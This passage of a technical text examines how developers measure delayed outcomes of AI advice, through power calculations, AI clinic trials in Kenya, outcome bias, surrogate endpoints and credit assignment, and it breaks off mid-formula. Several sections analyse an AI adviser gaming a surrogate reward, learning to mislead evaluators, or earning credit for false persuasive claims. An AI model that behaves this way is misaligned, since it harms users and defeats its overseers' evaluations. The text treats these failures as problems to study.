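Even a good adviser sometimes has bad luck, so a developer needs many results to tell good advisers from slightly worse ones. Suppose one adviser succeeds 60% of the time and another 55%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The number of cases needed for each adviser is then approximately

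n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For 60% and 55%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 cases each. At ten results a day, collecting them would take five months. Halving the difference to 2.5 points raises the requirement to about 6,080.

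Training doesn't need a significance test before every update, because many small, noisy improvements can add up. But the calculation applies whenever a developer has to decide which of two systems gives better advice.

### A clinic study with both ratings and outcomes

A study of medical advice in Kenya shows that an improvement can be much harder to detect in outcomes than in ratings. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn of possible errors. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis.

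Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits to ask whether they felt better. The difference between the two groups' answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234).

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Cases needed per group |
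|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, rated by physicians | 35% | 29% | 1,110 |
| Treatment errors, rated by physicians | 57% | 49% | 750 |
| Patients not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | 24,400 |

The error rates here follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues report. The last column is calculated with the formula above, assuming every case is independent, so the true requirements are probably higher.

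Only about 40% of patients answered the call, fewer than 8,000 per group. If the share of patients not feeling better had fallen in the same proportion as treatment errors, it would have dropped by about 0.5 percentage points. A study of this size would detect a drop that small only about one time in three. It could reliably detect a drop of about 0.9 points, from 4.3% to 3.4%. The patients' answers therefore neither confirm nor contradict the physicians' ratings.

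The ratings also have weaknesses. The physicians saw only written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool than in visits without it, while GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer when it rated the records. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's larger reduction may be an example of Goodhart's law, because a language model had already checked the notes during the visits.

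Patients' later behavior could also be misleading. Of those who received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Patients who received unnecessary drugs may also have been less ill to begin with. Either way, a system rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere might learn to encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

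Following up a larger share of patients did not settle whether the tool improved their outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of the same tool that lost contact with fewer than 1% of its roughly 9,700 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

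Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so each outcome carries little information about the quality of care. An expert who reads the notes can learn more from each case, unless the adviser has learned to write notes that impress experts.

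Collecting this evidence can also mean withholding a useful system. In the first study, the tool ran for the comparison group without showing clinicians its alerts. A young adult with chest pain in that group died after several red alerts, which might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen them. But turning on the display didn't guarantee survival. An infant in the other group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable.

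### Judges who know the result

Luck affects how advice turns out, and outcome bias adds to luck's effect on hindsight ratings. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk in both cases.

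Simple gambles produced the same effect. People rated someone who had turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave 7.5 if the person won and −6.5 if the person lost. In another experiment, students became more willing to let someone decide for them if that person had won two card draws, and less willing if the person had lost. This was true even when the loser had made the better choices, by abandoning a deck with an unknown mix of cards after it produced a losing card.

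Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough either, since PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study that found the bias in experienced pilots.

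Hindsight bias distorts a judge's view of how predictable the result was. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, in which people read a scenario and gave probabilities for several possible outcomes. Some had been told which outcome occurred and were asked to answer as if they didn't know. They gave that outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told. Outcome bias can occur even when the judge knows the correct probability, as in the heart operation case, but in ordinary life the two biases can reinforce each other.

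Outcome bias and hindsight bias can together lead evaluators to punish sound advice. Suppose the assistant has good evidence that television B is 95% likely to have 8K, says so and recommends it. The advice is right because buying B then scores 0.90 on average, while buying C scores only 0.72. But one buyer in 20 receives a 4K set and scores −1. An evaluator with outcome bias marks the advice down, and one with hindsight bias also thinks the assistant should have seen the problem coming, so an honest "95%" looks like an exaggeration.

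Evaluators should still consider results. The judges in these experiments knew everything relevant, but people who rate an AI system usually don't. Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are a reasonable guide when judges have little other information, especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive them. An assistant that earns reward by pleasing its evaluators has the equivalent of such a motive. If its evaluators ignored results and relied on the assistant's account of its reasons, they would be giving foresight feedback again.

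### Three ways to reduce the effect of luck

The simplest remedy is to average over many cases. If evaluators give 1 to every good result and −1 to every bad one, outcome bias does little harm in the long run, because recommending B, which turns out well 95% of the time, still averages 0.90. But averaging doesn't help if evaluators overreact to failures. If they give a useless television −5, B averages 0.70 and C still averages 0.72, so training favours the worse advice, and does so more consistently as cases are added.

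Averaging also works less well when the same luck affects many cases. If 10,000 students take a recommended course just before a recession, their results are in some ways closer to one observation than to 10,000. The planners of the second clinic trial similarly enlarged their sample because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Comparing outcomes with a baseline can remove some of this shared luck. A recession also hurts students who took a different course at the same time, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either group's success rate. The choice of baseline can change the result. In the clinic trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds of failure were lower once the researchers compared similar cases.

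Testing both advisers on the same cases is even more efficient. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of cases needed falls to about 1 − ρ times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, about 306 shared cases would replace 1,530 separate cases for each adviser. A simulator makes this possible because it can replay the same customer with a different assistant, while a real person can live through the consequences of only one decision.

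A simulator can also show the evaluator several possible results of the same decision. In the earlier example where B had a 60% chance of having 8K, an evaluator who saw one simulated delivery could pick B six times in ten, although C was the better purchase. An evaluator who instead saw ten simulated deliveries and compared average scores would pick B only if at least nine of the ten sets had 8K, which happens about 5% of the time.

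Ten results are not always enough. When B has a 95% chance and is the better purchase, an evaluator who sees ten deliveries picks it 91% of the time, slightly less often than one who sees a single delivery. An evaluator who sees 100 picks it over 99% of the time. Extra samples can't correct a simulator that has the wrong probabilities. Presentation may matter too, because the students who rated the heart operation knew the odds and still reacted to the single result they were shown. An evaluator should probably see the whole range of results without one of them standing out.

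### Cheap feedback for training and expensive feedback for release

Even if a developer never trains on slow outcomes, they can inform the decision to release or withdraw a system. In an online exchange, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo disagreed about how much protection this offers.

Ngo distinguished feedback cheap enough to use in training from feedback affordable only for evaluating a finished system. Expensive feedback can cover longer periods, and Ngo expected that whole academic disciplines might study the effects of the most powerful systems. A system never trained on these evaluations would have had little opportunity to learn to game them. Another participant in the discussion suggested that developers could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on evaluating a finished system as on a piece of training feedback, because they need to do the evaluation only once.

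Christiano expected a much smaller gap, because developers will keep changing the training until their systems do well in the expensive evaluations. They could also train a model to predict the results of those evaluations and use its predictions as a reward. Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans. He saw a close to 50% chance that useful long-term consequences would be too expensive for training. Training that already worked for tasks lasting from a second to a month would cover about six powers of ten in duration, and extending it to two years would add only about one more.

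Ngo replied that choosing between systems by their results over a year is too slow to have much effect, and that most improvement comes from deliberate design and from experiments that take days or weeks. Christiano worried that a system could learn to do whatever evaluators will rate highly, and would then look good whether the evaluation took few resources or many. Both considered the question unsettled and thought the answer depended largely on how AI systems generalise from short tasks to long ones.

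Ten thousand examples is a reasonable number. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train each of their assistants, and the second clinic trial recruited almost as many patients in 12 weeks, though it followed each for only 14 days. The more serious difficulty is getting examples of plans the new system recommended. Historical records are easy to get and can help train a predictor, but they describe people's own plans, so they don't show how a new system might mislead its users. To learn that, a developer would have to let 10,000 people follow the system's advice for a year. If those people were split evenly between two versions, the developer could detect a difference in success rates of about 3 percentage points, but might have replaced both versions by then.

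Year-long results are therefore more practical as an occasional test than as a regular source of reward. Repeated use also makes them a weaker test. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions on 1,530 cases each and releases the one with the best results, luck alone will make its measured success rate about 2 percentage points too high on average. If some versions are better at misleading the people who evaluate them at the end of the year, this procedure will tend to select those versions, even though none of them trained on the results.

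## Surrogate measures for outcomes that arrive too late

When the results of advice take a year to arrive, a developer can train on a surrogate, an earlier measurement that predicts them. Cancer researchers use tumour size in place of survival, and a shop might use satisfaction after a week in place of satisfaction after six months. A surrogate can fail even when it has predicted the outcome well in the past.

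### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for medical trials. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main requirement is that

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

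In other words, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose two assistants advise students on online courses, and the final exam mark is the surrogate for finding a job. Students with the same mark must be equally likely to find a job, whichever assistant advised them. If one assistant's students are more likely to find a job than the other's at the same mark, its advice affects their job prospects in some way the exam doesn't measure.

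*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* points out that a surrogate can meet this standard for one treatment and fail it for another. Checking a surrogate also requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, so someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. The medical reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

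### The surrogate index

One measurement seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome:

1. Find old records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. They don't need to show who received which treatment.
2. Fit a model to these records that predicts the outcome from the early measurements and people's background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
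3. Run a new randomised experiment and wait only for the early measurements.
4. Calculate the index for each participant, and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's.

With a simple linear model, this amounts to

estimated late effect = c₁ × (effect on measurement 1) + c₂ × (effect on measurement 2) + …

where the old records supply each c and the new experiment supplies the effects. Suppose old records link finishing a course to a 20-point higher chance of a job, and each extra exam mark to 0.4 points. If a new assistant raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points and the average mark by 5, the estimated effect on employment is 0.10 × 20 + 5 × 0.4, or 4 percentage points.

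The method requires three assumptions. The first is that the groups compared in the new experiment are similar, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the early measurements, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion. The third is comparability, meaning that people with the same early measurements and background have the same chances of each later outcome in the old records as in the new experiment.

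Athey and colleagues tested the method on data from randomised trials, begun in the late 1980s, of a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate this figure from its early results, using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to fit the index. A simpler estimate assumes the effect seen so far will continue.

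| Quarters of early data | Effect if the early effect continued | Effect according to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple estimate was far too high. The index came close after a year and a half, partly because the nine-year average includes those first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points.

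Because the researchers had the full data, they could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of measurements, they found no clear violation of Prentice's criterion, but comparability failed. The estimate may still have been good because the resulting differences were only about one percentage point. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the same data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The index is therefore precise largely because of an assumption that a developer can't check until the late outcomes arrive.

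### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had reason to hope that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this.

Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found, for 1,727 of them, a drug that suppressed their irregular beats. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to their drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs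 and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The irregular beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes one possible explanation, that the drugs slowed the electrical signal through the heart and so made a different, lethal rhythm easier to start.

In a smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, the surrogate looked good partly because it left out patients who had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that heart recordings in week six showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients who had started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo.

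### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. In an invented example, a steady heartbeat lowers a patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, and a drug gives more patients a steady heartbeat. But the drug also has another effect that adds 5 points to the risk of everyone who takes it, so deaths rise overall.

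| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a steady heartbeat | 400 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (5%) | 90 (10%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 600 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 60 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| All deaths | 80 | 105 |

A surrogate index fitted to untreated patients would predict 55 deaths with the drug, 25 fewer than without it, but the drug actually increases deaths by 25.

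The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. Suppose a redesigned course helps 30 busy students finish who otherwise wouldn't have, and finishing raises each one's chance of getting a job by 10 percentage points. The redesign also drives away 10 students who would have finished and gained 50 points each. Completions rise by 20, but the expected number of jobs falls by 2, even though finishing helps every student who does it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a surrogate's positive causal effect on the outcome is not enough to rule out the paradox.

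*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards or leave it unchanged, and at any given value of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated ones. The heart drug in the example fails the third condition because it raises the death rate at both kinds of heartbeat. A developer can check the second condition early, but the third depends on the late outcome under the new treatment.

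### Training an adviser on a surrogate

The doctors in CAST chose their drugs before they knew the trial's results, but an AI system in training keeps changing its behaviour in whatever way raises the surrogate, even when the change does nothing for the outcome. Athey and colleagues use clicks as an example of a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predict purchases if past advertisements were informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product.

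Suppose a shop rewards its television adviser for buyers' satisfaction one week after purchase, because satisfaction after six months takes too long to measure. Two sets meet the buyers' requirement. Set D has a brighter picture and satisfies 95% of its buyers in the first week, but half of all D sets develop a fault in month three that leaves their owners dissatisfied. Set E satisfies only 80% of its buyers in the first week but doesn't develop the fault.

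Of the buyers who are satisfied after a week, 90% of those with E and 45% of those with D are still satisfied after six months. Of the buyers who are not satisfied after a week, 20% of those with E and 10% of those with D are satisfied after six months. The old adviser sent only 5% of buyers to D. In its records, about 87% of buyers who were satisfied after a week were still satisfied after six months, compared with 20% of the others. The shop uses these last two figures as its surrogate index and trains a new adviser on it.

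| Share of buyers sent to D | Satisfied after a week | Predicted to be satisfied after six months | Actually satisfied after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (old adviser) | 81% | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 88% | 79% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% | 84% | 43% |

The index predicts the old adviser's results exactly. Training then moves the adviser towards D, and each step improves the predicted result but worsens the actual one, which nobody sees until month three.

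Refitting the index on newer data doesn't solve the problem. Once every buyer gets D, 45% of those who were satisfied after a week are satisfied later, along with 10% of the others. The new index correctly predicts 43% for D, so its average prediction is accurate again. But it predicts only 38% for E, whose true figure is 76%, so the adviser still earns more by recommending D.

The shop could add the television model to the index, since even the old records include some buyers of D. That would work until the adviser came across a model with no history, or found a way to raise early satisfaction that was unrelated to the television. Suppose a cheerful message on day six raises first-week satisfaction with E from 80% to 95%. Under the original index, the adviser would get credit for about 10 more satisfied buyers per hundred after six months, although the televisions are the same. Measuring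 satisfaction after four months would reveal the fault in D, but the shop would have to wait much longer.

### Early signals in advertising and recommendation

Internet companies have faced this problem for years, because short experiments can favour changes that drive users away later. An early case was Google's search advertising, where showing more advertisements brings in more money at first, but people who see poor ones learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. The company showed two groups of users different advertisements, usually for about three months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked reflected what they had learned.

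The team then built a model that predicted this learned change from measurements available early. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the change depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google used the results to change how it ranked advertisements, and cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited users and the business. Each three-month study supplied only one data point for the model, which could not predict how people would react to changes in page design.

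A recommendation system has the added problem that new products keep arriving. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, consider an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. Waiting 90 days to learn about each new book would be costly, so they split the prediction in two:

P(finishes | book) = sum over early signals of P(finishes | early signal) × P(early signal | book)

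The early signal might be how far a reader gets in the first day, so the system soon learns how readers respond to a new book. It learns more slowly how early reading relates to finishing, but it can use what it learned from older books. Mann and colleagues proved that, apart from other factors, the regret then grows with D + N instead of D × N, where D is the delay in rounds and N is the number of items. For a delay of 100 rounds and 1,000 books, D + N is 1,100 and D × N is 100,000.

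The proof assumes that once the early signal is known, the book gives no further information about who will finish. This is Prentice's criterion with the book in place of the treatment. Long books probably violate it, since reading 50 pages in a day is weaker evidence that someone will finish when 900 remain. The researchers therefore added a correction for each item, which the system learns as late outcomes arrive. They tested systems that predicted activity on software projects, and the kind of project changed partway through the test. The two systems that used early signals recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that waited for outcomes. Of those two, the one with the correction was more accurate. These systems only made predictions, and the researchers fixed the order of items in advance, so the tests don't show what happens when a recommender learns to change the early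 signal. The same concern applies to learned value functions, which predict later reward from an agent's current situation.

### How often surrogates point the wrong way

In ordinary product decisions, early results are usually a fair guide to later ones. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. They also found that an early measure of the target outcome is often hard to improve on as a surrogate, such as using visits in the first week to stand in for visits after six months.

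*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index's estimates with actual two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but agreement was easier because most tests found no significant effect. If Netflix had launched every change the index favoured, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches, and Netflix would have missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results favoured.

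The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are more relevant to persuasive advice. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. In both cases, the early measurement favoured content that attracted people at first but disappointed them later.

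The reassuring average may also reflect which experiments companies keep running. Companies tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less evidence about how well surrogates predict harm. Most of this work also uses activity or revenue as the late outcome, and both can stay high among users who keep following bad advice.

Learning the link between early measurements and later outcomes from old records, without experiments, adds another source of error. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the records exaggerate how much an increase in use this week will raise use next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can make a surrogate overstate long-term benefits even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements. The experts Sigerson and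 colleagues consulted preferred to learn the link from past long-run experiments, though few companies have enough of them.

Newer statistical methods are meant to account for such errors. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) proposes a test of whether a surrogate stays aligned with the treatment's effect on the outcome across a specified range of possible conditions. The test helps if that range includes the adviser's new behaviour, but an adviser in training may find behaviour that nobody thought to include.

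### When to recheck the surrogate

How often a surrogate needs checking against the real outcome depends mainly on how fast the adviser changes. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned from old experiments on notifications can go out of date as the notifications change. One expert described a team that found activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 and then sent notifications every seven days, which would break the link. Checking on a fixed schedule is unreliable because a link that has held for years can fail with the adviser's next release.

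A developer should therefore start a new long-run comparison whenever the adviser's behaviour changes substantially or the surrogate rises above the range seen in earlier comparisons. If training is continuous, starting a new group of users every month is a reasonable default. In the television example, the shop would keep assigning a small random share of buyers to the old adviser. Six months later, it would compare buyers who had used each adviser and been equally satisfied after a week. If the new adviser steers everyone to D, 45% of its satisfied buyers are still satisfied by then, against 87% of the old adviser's. Fewer than 20 such buyers in each group would be enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 800 in each.

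Each of these checks still takes six months, so the shop also has to limit how much the adviser can change before the first results arrive. The shop can look for serious harm sooner by counting repair requests in month three, just as the CAST investigators tracked deaths during the trial and stopped the two drugs early.

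## Assigning credit for a delayed outcome

Even when a result arrives in time and the measurement is sound, a developer has to work out how much each earlier action contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose an assistant advises a student over several weeks. It asks about the student's experience, describes what employers want, recommends an online course and later helps with job applications. The student decides whether to enrol and how hard to study, a friend mentions a vacancy, and local firms happen to be hiring. Six months later the developer receives a single number, 1 if the student has a job and 0 if not.

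### Rewarding every step with the final result

The total reward that follows an action is called its return. The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, credits every action with the return that followed it. A common version for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's score is its return minus the group's average. If six of eight attempts succeed, every action in a successful attempt scores 0.25 and every action in a failed one scores −0.75. These scores apply even to useless actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones.

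These errors cancel out over many attempts, because useful actions occur more often in successes. But longer tasks need more attempts. Suppose each decision independently adds 1 to the return half of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 0.25. When a developer measures the effect of one decision, the variation from all the others is noise. The variance of that noise is 0.25 with one other decision and 25 with 100 others, so the same precision takes about 100 times as many attempts.

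In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) similarly estimates that with 100 turns and a single success-or-failure reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than with one turn. Such lengths are realistic, since the average attempt in one test of programming agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

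GRPO's average also becomes a worse standard of comparison as an attempt goes on, because it describes the chance of success at the start. An agent that has just found the right document is far more likely to succeed than the average suggests. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) that this mismatch grew with the number of turns in a search task. In extreme cases, subtracting the average can add more noise than it removes.

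### Predicting the result along the way

Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise with a second model, the critic, which predicts the final return from each intermediate situation. An action's credit is the change in that prediction, plus any reward that arrives immediately:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

V is the critic's prediction, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount for later rewards. In the student's case, the only reward comes at the end. Without discounting, the predictions might be as follows.

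| Event | Predicted chance of a job afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation begins | 0.50 | |
| The assistant asks about the student's experience | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| The assistant recommends a course | 0.65 | +0.13 |
| The student enrols and finishes | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Local firms stop hiring | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| A friend's tip leads to a job | 1.00 | +0.55 |

The changes add up to 0.50, the difference between the result and the first prediction. The assistant's two actions account for 0.15 of this in total, and the student, the friend and the job market account for the rest. Monte Carlo estimation would have credited each of the assistant's actions with the whole result.

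The critic can learn in the same way, by moving each prediction towards the next one. A developer can then update the assistant before the final results arrive, which is useful when they take months. But errors in the critic's predictions can bias the credit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider such bias more harmful than noise, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

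Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. Their alternative first trains a network on completed attempts to predict the final return from the events so far (return decomposition). It then gives each step the change in that prediction as an immediate reward (reward redistribution). They also proved that redistributing the reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

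### Looking back from the result

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and ask how relevant an earlier action was to it. Let π be the probability that the agent would choose an action in a given situation, and let h be the probability that it had chosen that action, given the return Z that followed. The action's credit is

(1 − π/h) × Z

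Suppose the assistant recommends course A to half of the students in the same situation, and 80% of the students who later found a job had received that recommendation. Then π is 0.5, h is 0.8, and the weight is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. If a job counts as a return of 1, the recommendation receives a credit of 0.375 each time a student who received it finds a job. If h were also 0.5, students who received the recommendation would be just as likely to find a job as those who didn't, and the weight would be 0. If h were 0.4, the weight would be −0.25.

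On average, the formula gives the same answer as an ordinary comparison of success rates. Suppose half of all these students find a job. The figures above then imply that 80% of students told to take A succeed, 30 points above the average. The formula gives 0.375 in 80% of those cases and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.30.

Hindsight credit assignment reduces noise. Suppose the assistant wishes half of the students good luck, which doesn't affect their results. Monte Carlo estimation, after subtracting the average, gives the good wishes a credit of 0.5 when a student succeeds and −0.5 when one fails, so it takes many cases to see that they had no effect. Hindsight credit assignment gives them exactly 0 every time, provided that h is accurate.

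The hard part is getting an accurate h. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning it efficiently from limited data among the method's open questions. Language makes this harder because an assistant rarely writes exactly the same message twice, so there are few repeated actions to count.

### Rescoring a language agent's recorded actions

Several methods from 2026 use the language model itself to estimate how likely an action looks in hindsight. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add the successful final outcome to the model's prompt and calculate how probable the words of each recorded action become. Actions that score above the average for that attempt receive more credit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar calculation, but with the user's next message instead of the final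 outcome.

An action can score highly in hindsight just because it was already likely. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) therefore scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, and uses the ratio of the two scores. It then compares actions taken from the same situation. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the model what followed each turn, and concentrates training on the turns where this changes the probabilities most.

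All three groups tested their methods on WebShop, in which an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a written request, and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The table gives some of their success rates.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Task | GRPO | With rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 91.4% |
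| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 1.5 billion | WebShop | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 96.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.7 billion | WebShop | 56.4% | 75.2% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the models and training set-ups differ. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took their GRPO figures from earlier publications, so part of their gain may come from differences in set-up.

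*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra scoring. If each action always leads to the same next situation, Bayes' rule makes h/π equal to the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. In the course example, both ratios are 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. *GraphHCA* estimates these chances by pooling attempts that pass through the same situations, and reports gains of up to 24.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld. Pooling is harder for conversations with real people, which rarely pass through exactly the same situation twice.

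These methods are meant to make learning more efficient, not to prevent persuasion. In WebShop and ALFWorld, a program checks whether the agent completed the task, so the agent has nobody to persuade. The methods leave the final reward unchanged. If that reward is a user's early rating, better credit assignment could make the problem worse by identifying persuasive statements faster. Suppose an assistant makes a false claim in half of its conversations, and the claim appears in 80% of its top-rated conversations. If a top rating counts as a return of 1, the false claim receives a credit of 0.375 each time, the same as the useful recommendation did.

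### A critic that persuasive text can sway

Critics may create another opening for persuasion. A critic that reads a conversation and predicts its outcome makes its estimate before the outcome is known, like a person giving foresight feedback, so text that persuades a buyer may also raise the critic's estimate. This is an inference from how critics work, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a buyer who needs 8K resolution is about to order television B, and 30% of sets like B have it. The critic estimates a 0.3 chance of a suitable purchase. The assistant then promises that B has 8K, and the estimate rises to 0.9, so the promise is immediately credited with 0.6. When the set arrives, the estimate falls by 0.6 on average, but that drop is credited to a later step.

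How much of the correction reaches the promise depends on the training method. Schulman and colleagues calculate an action's credit from the change δ₀ that follows it directly and the later changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Without discounting, the formula is

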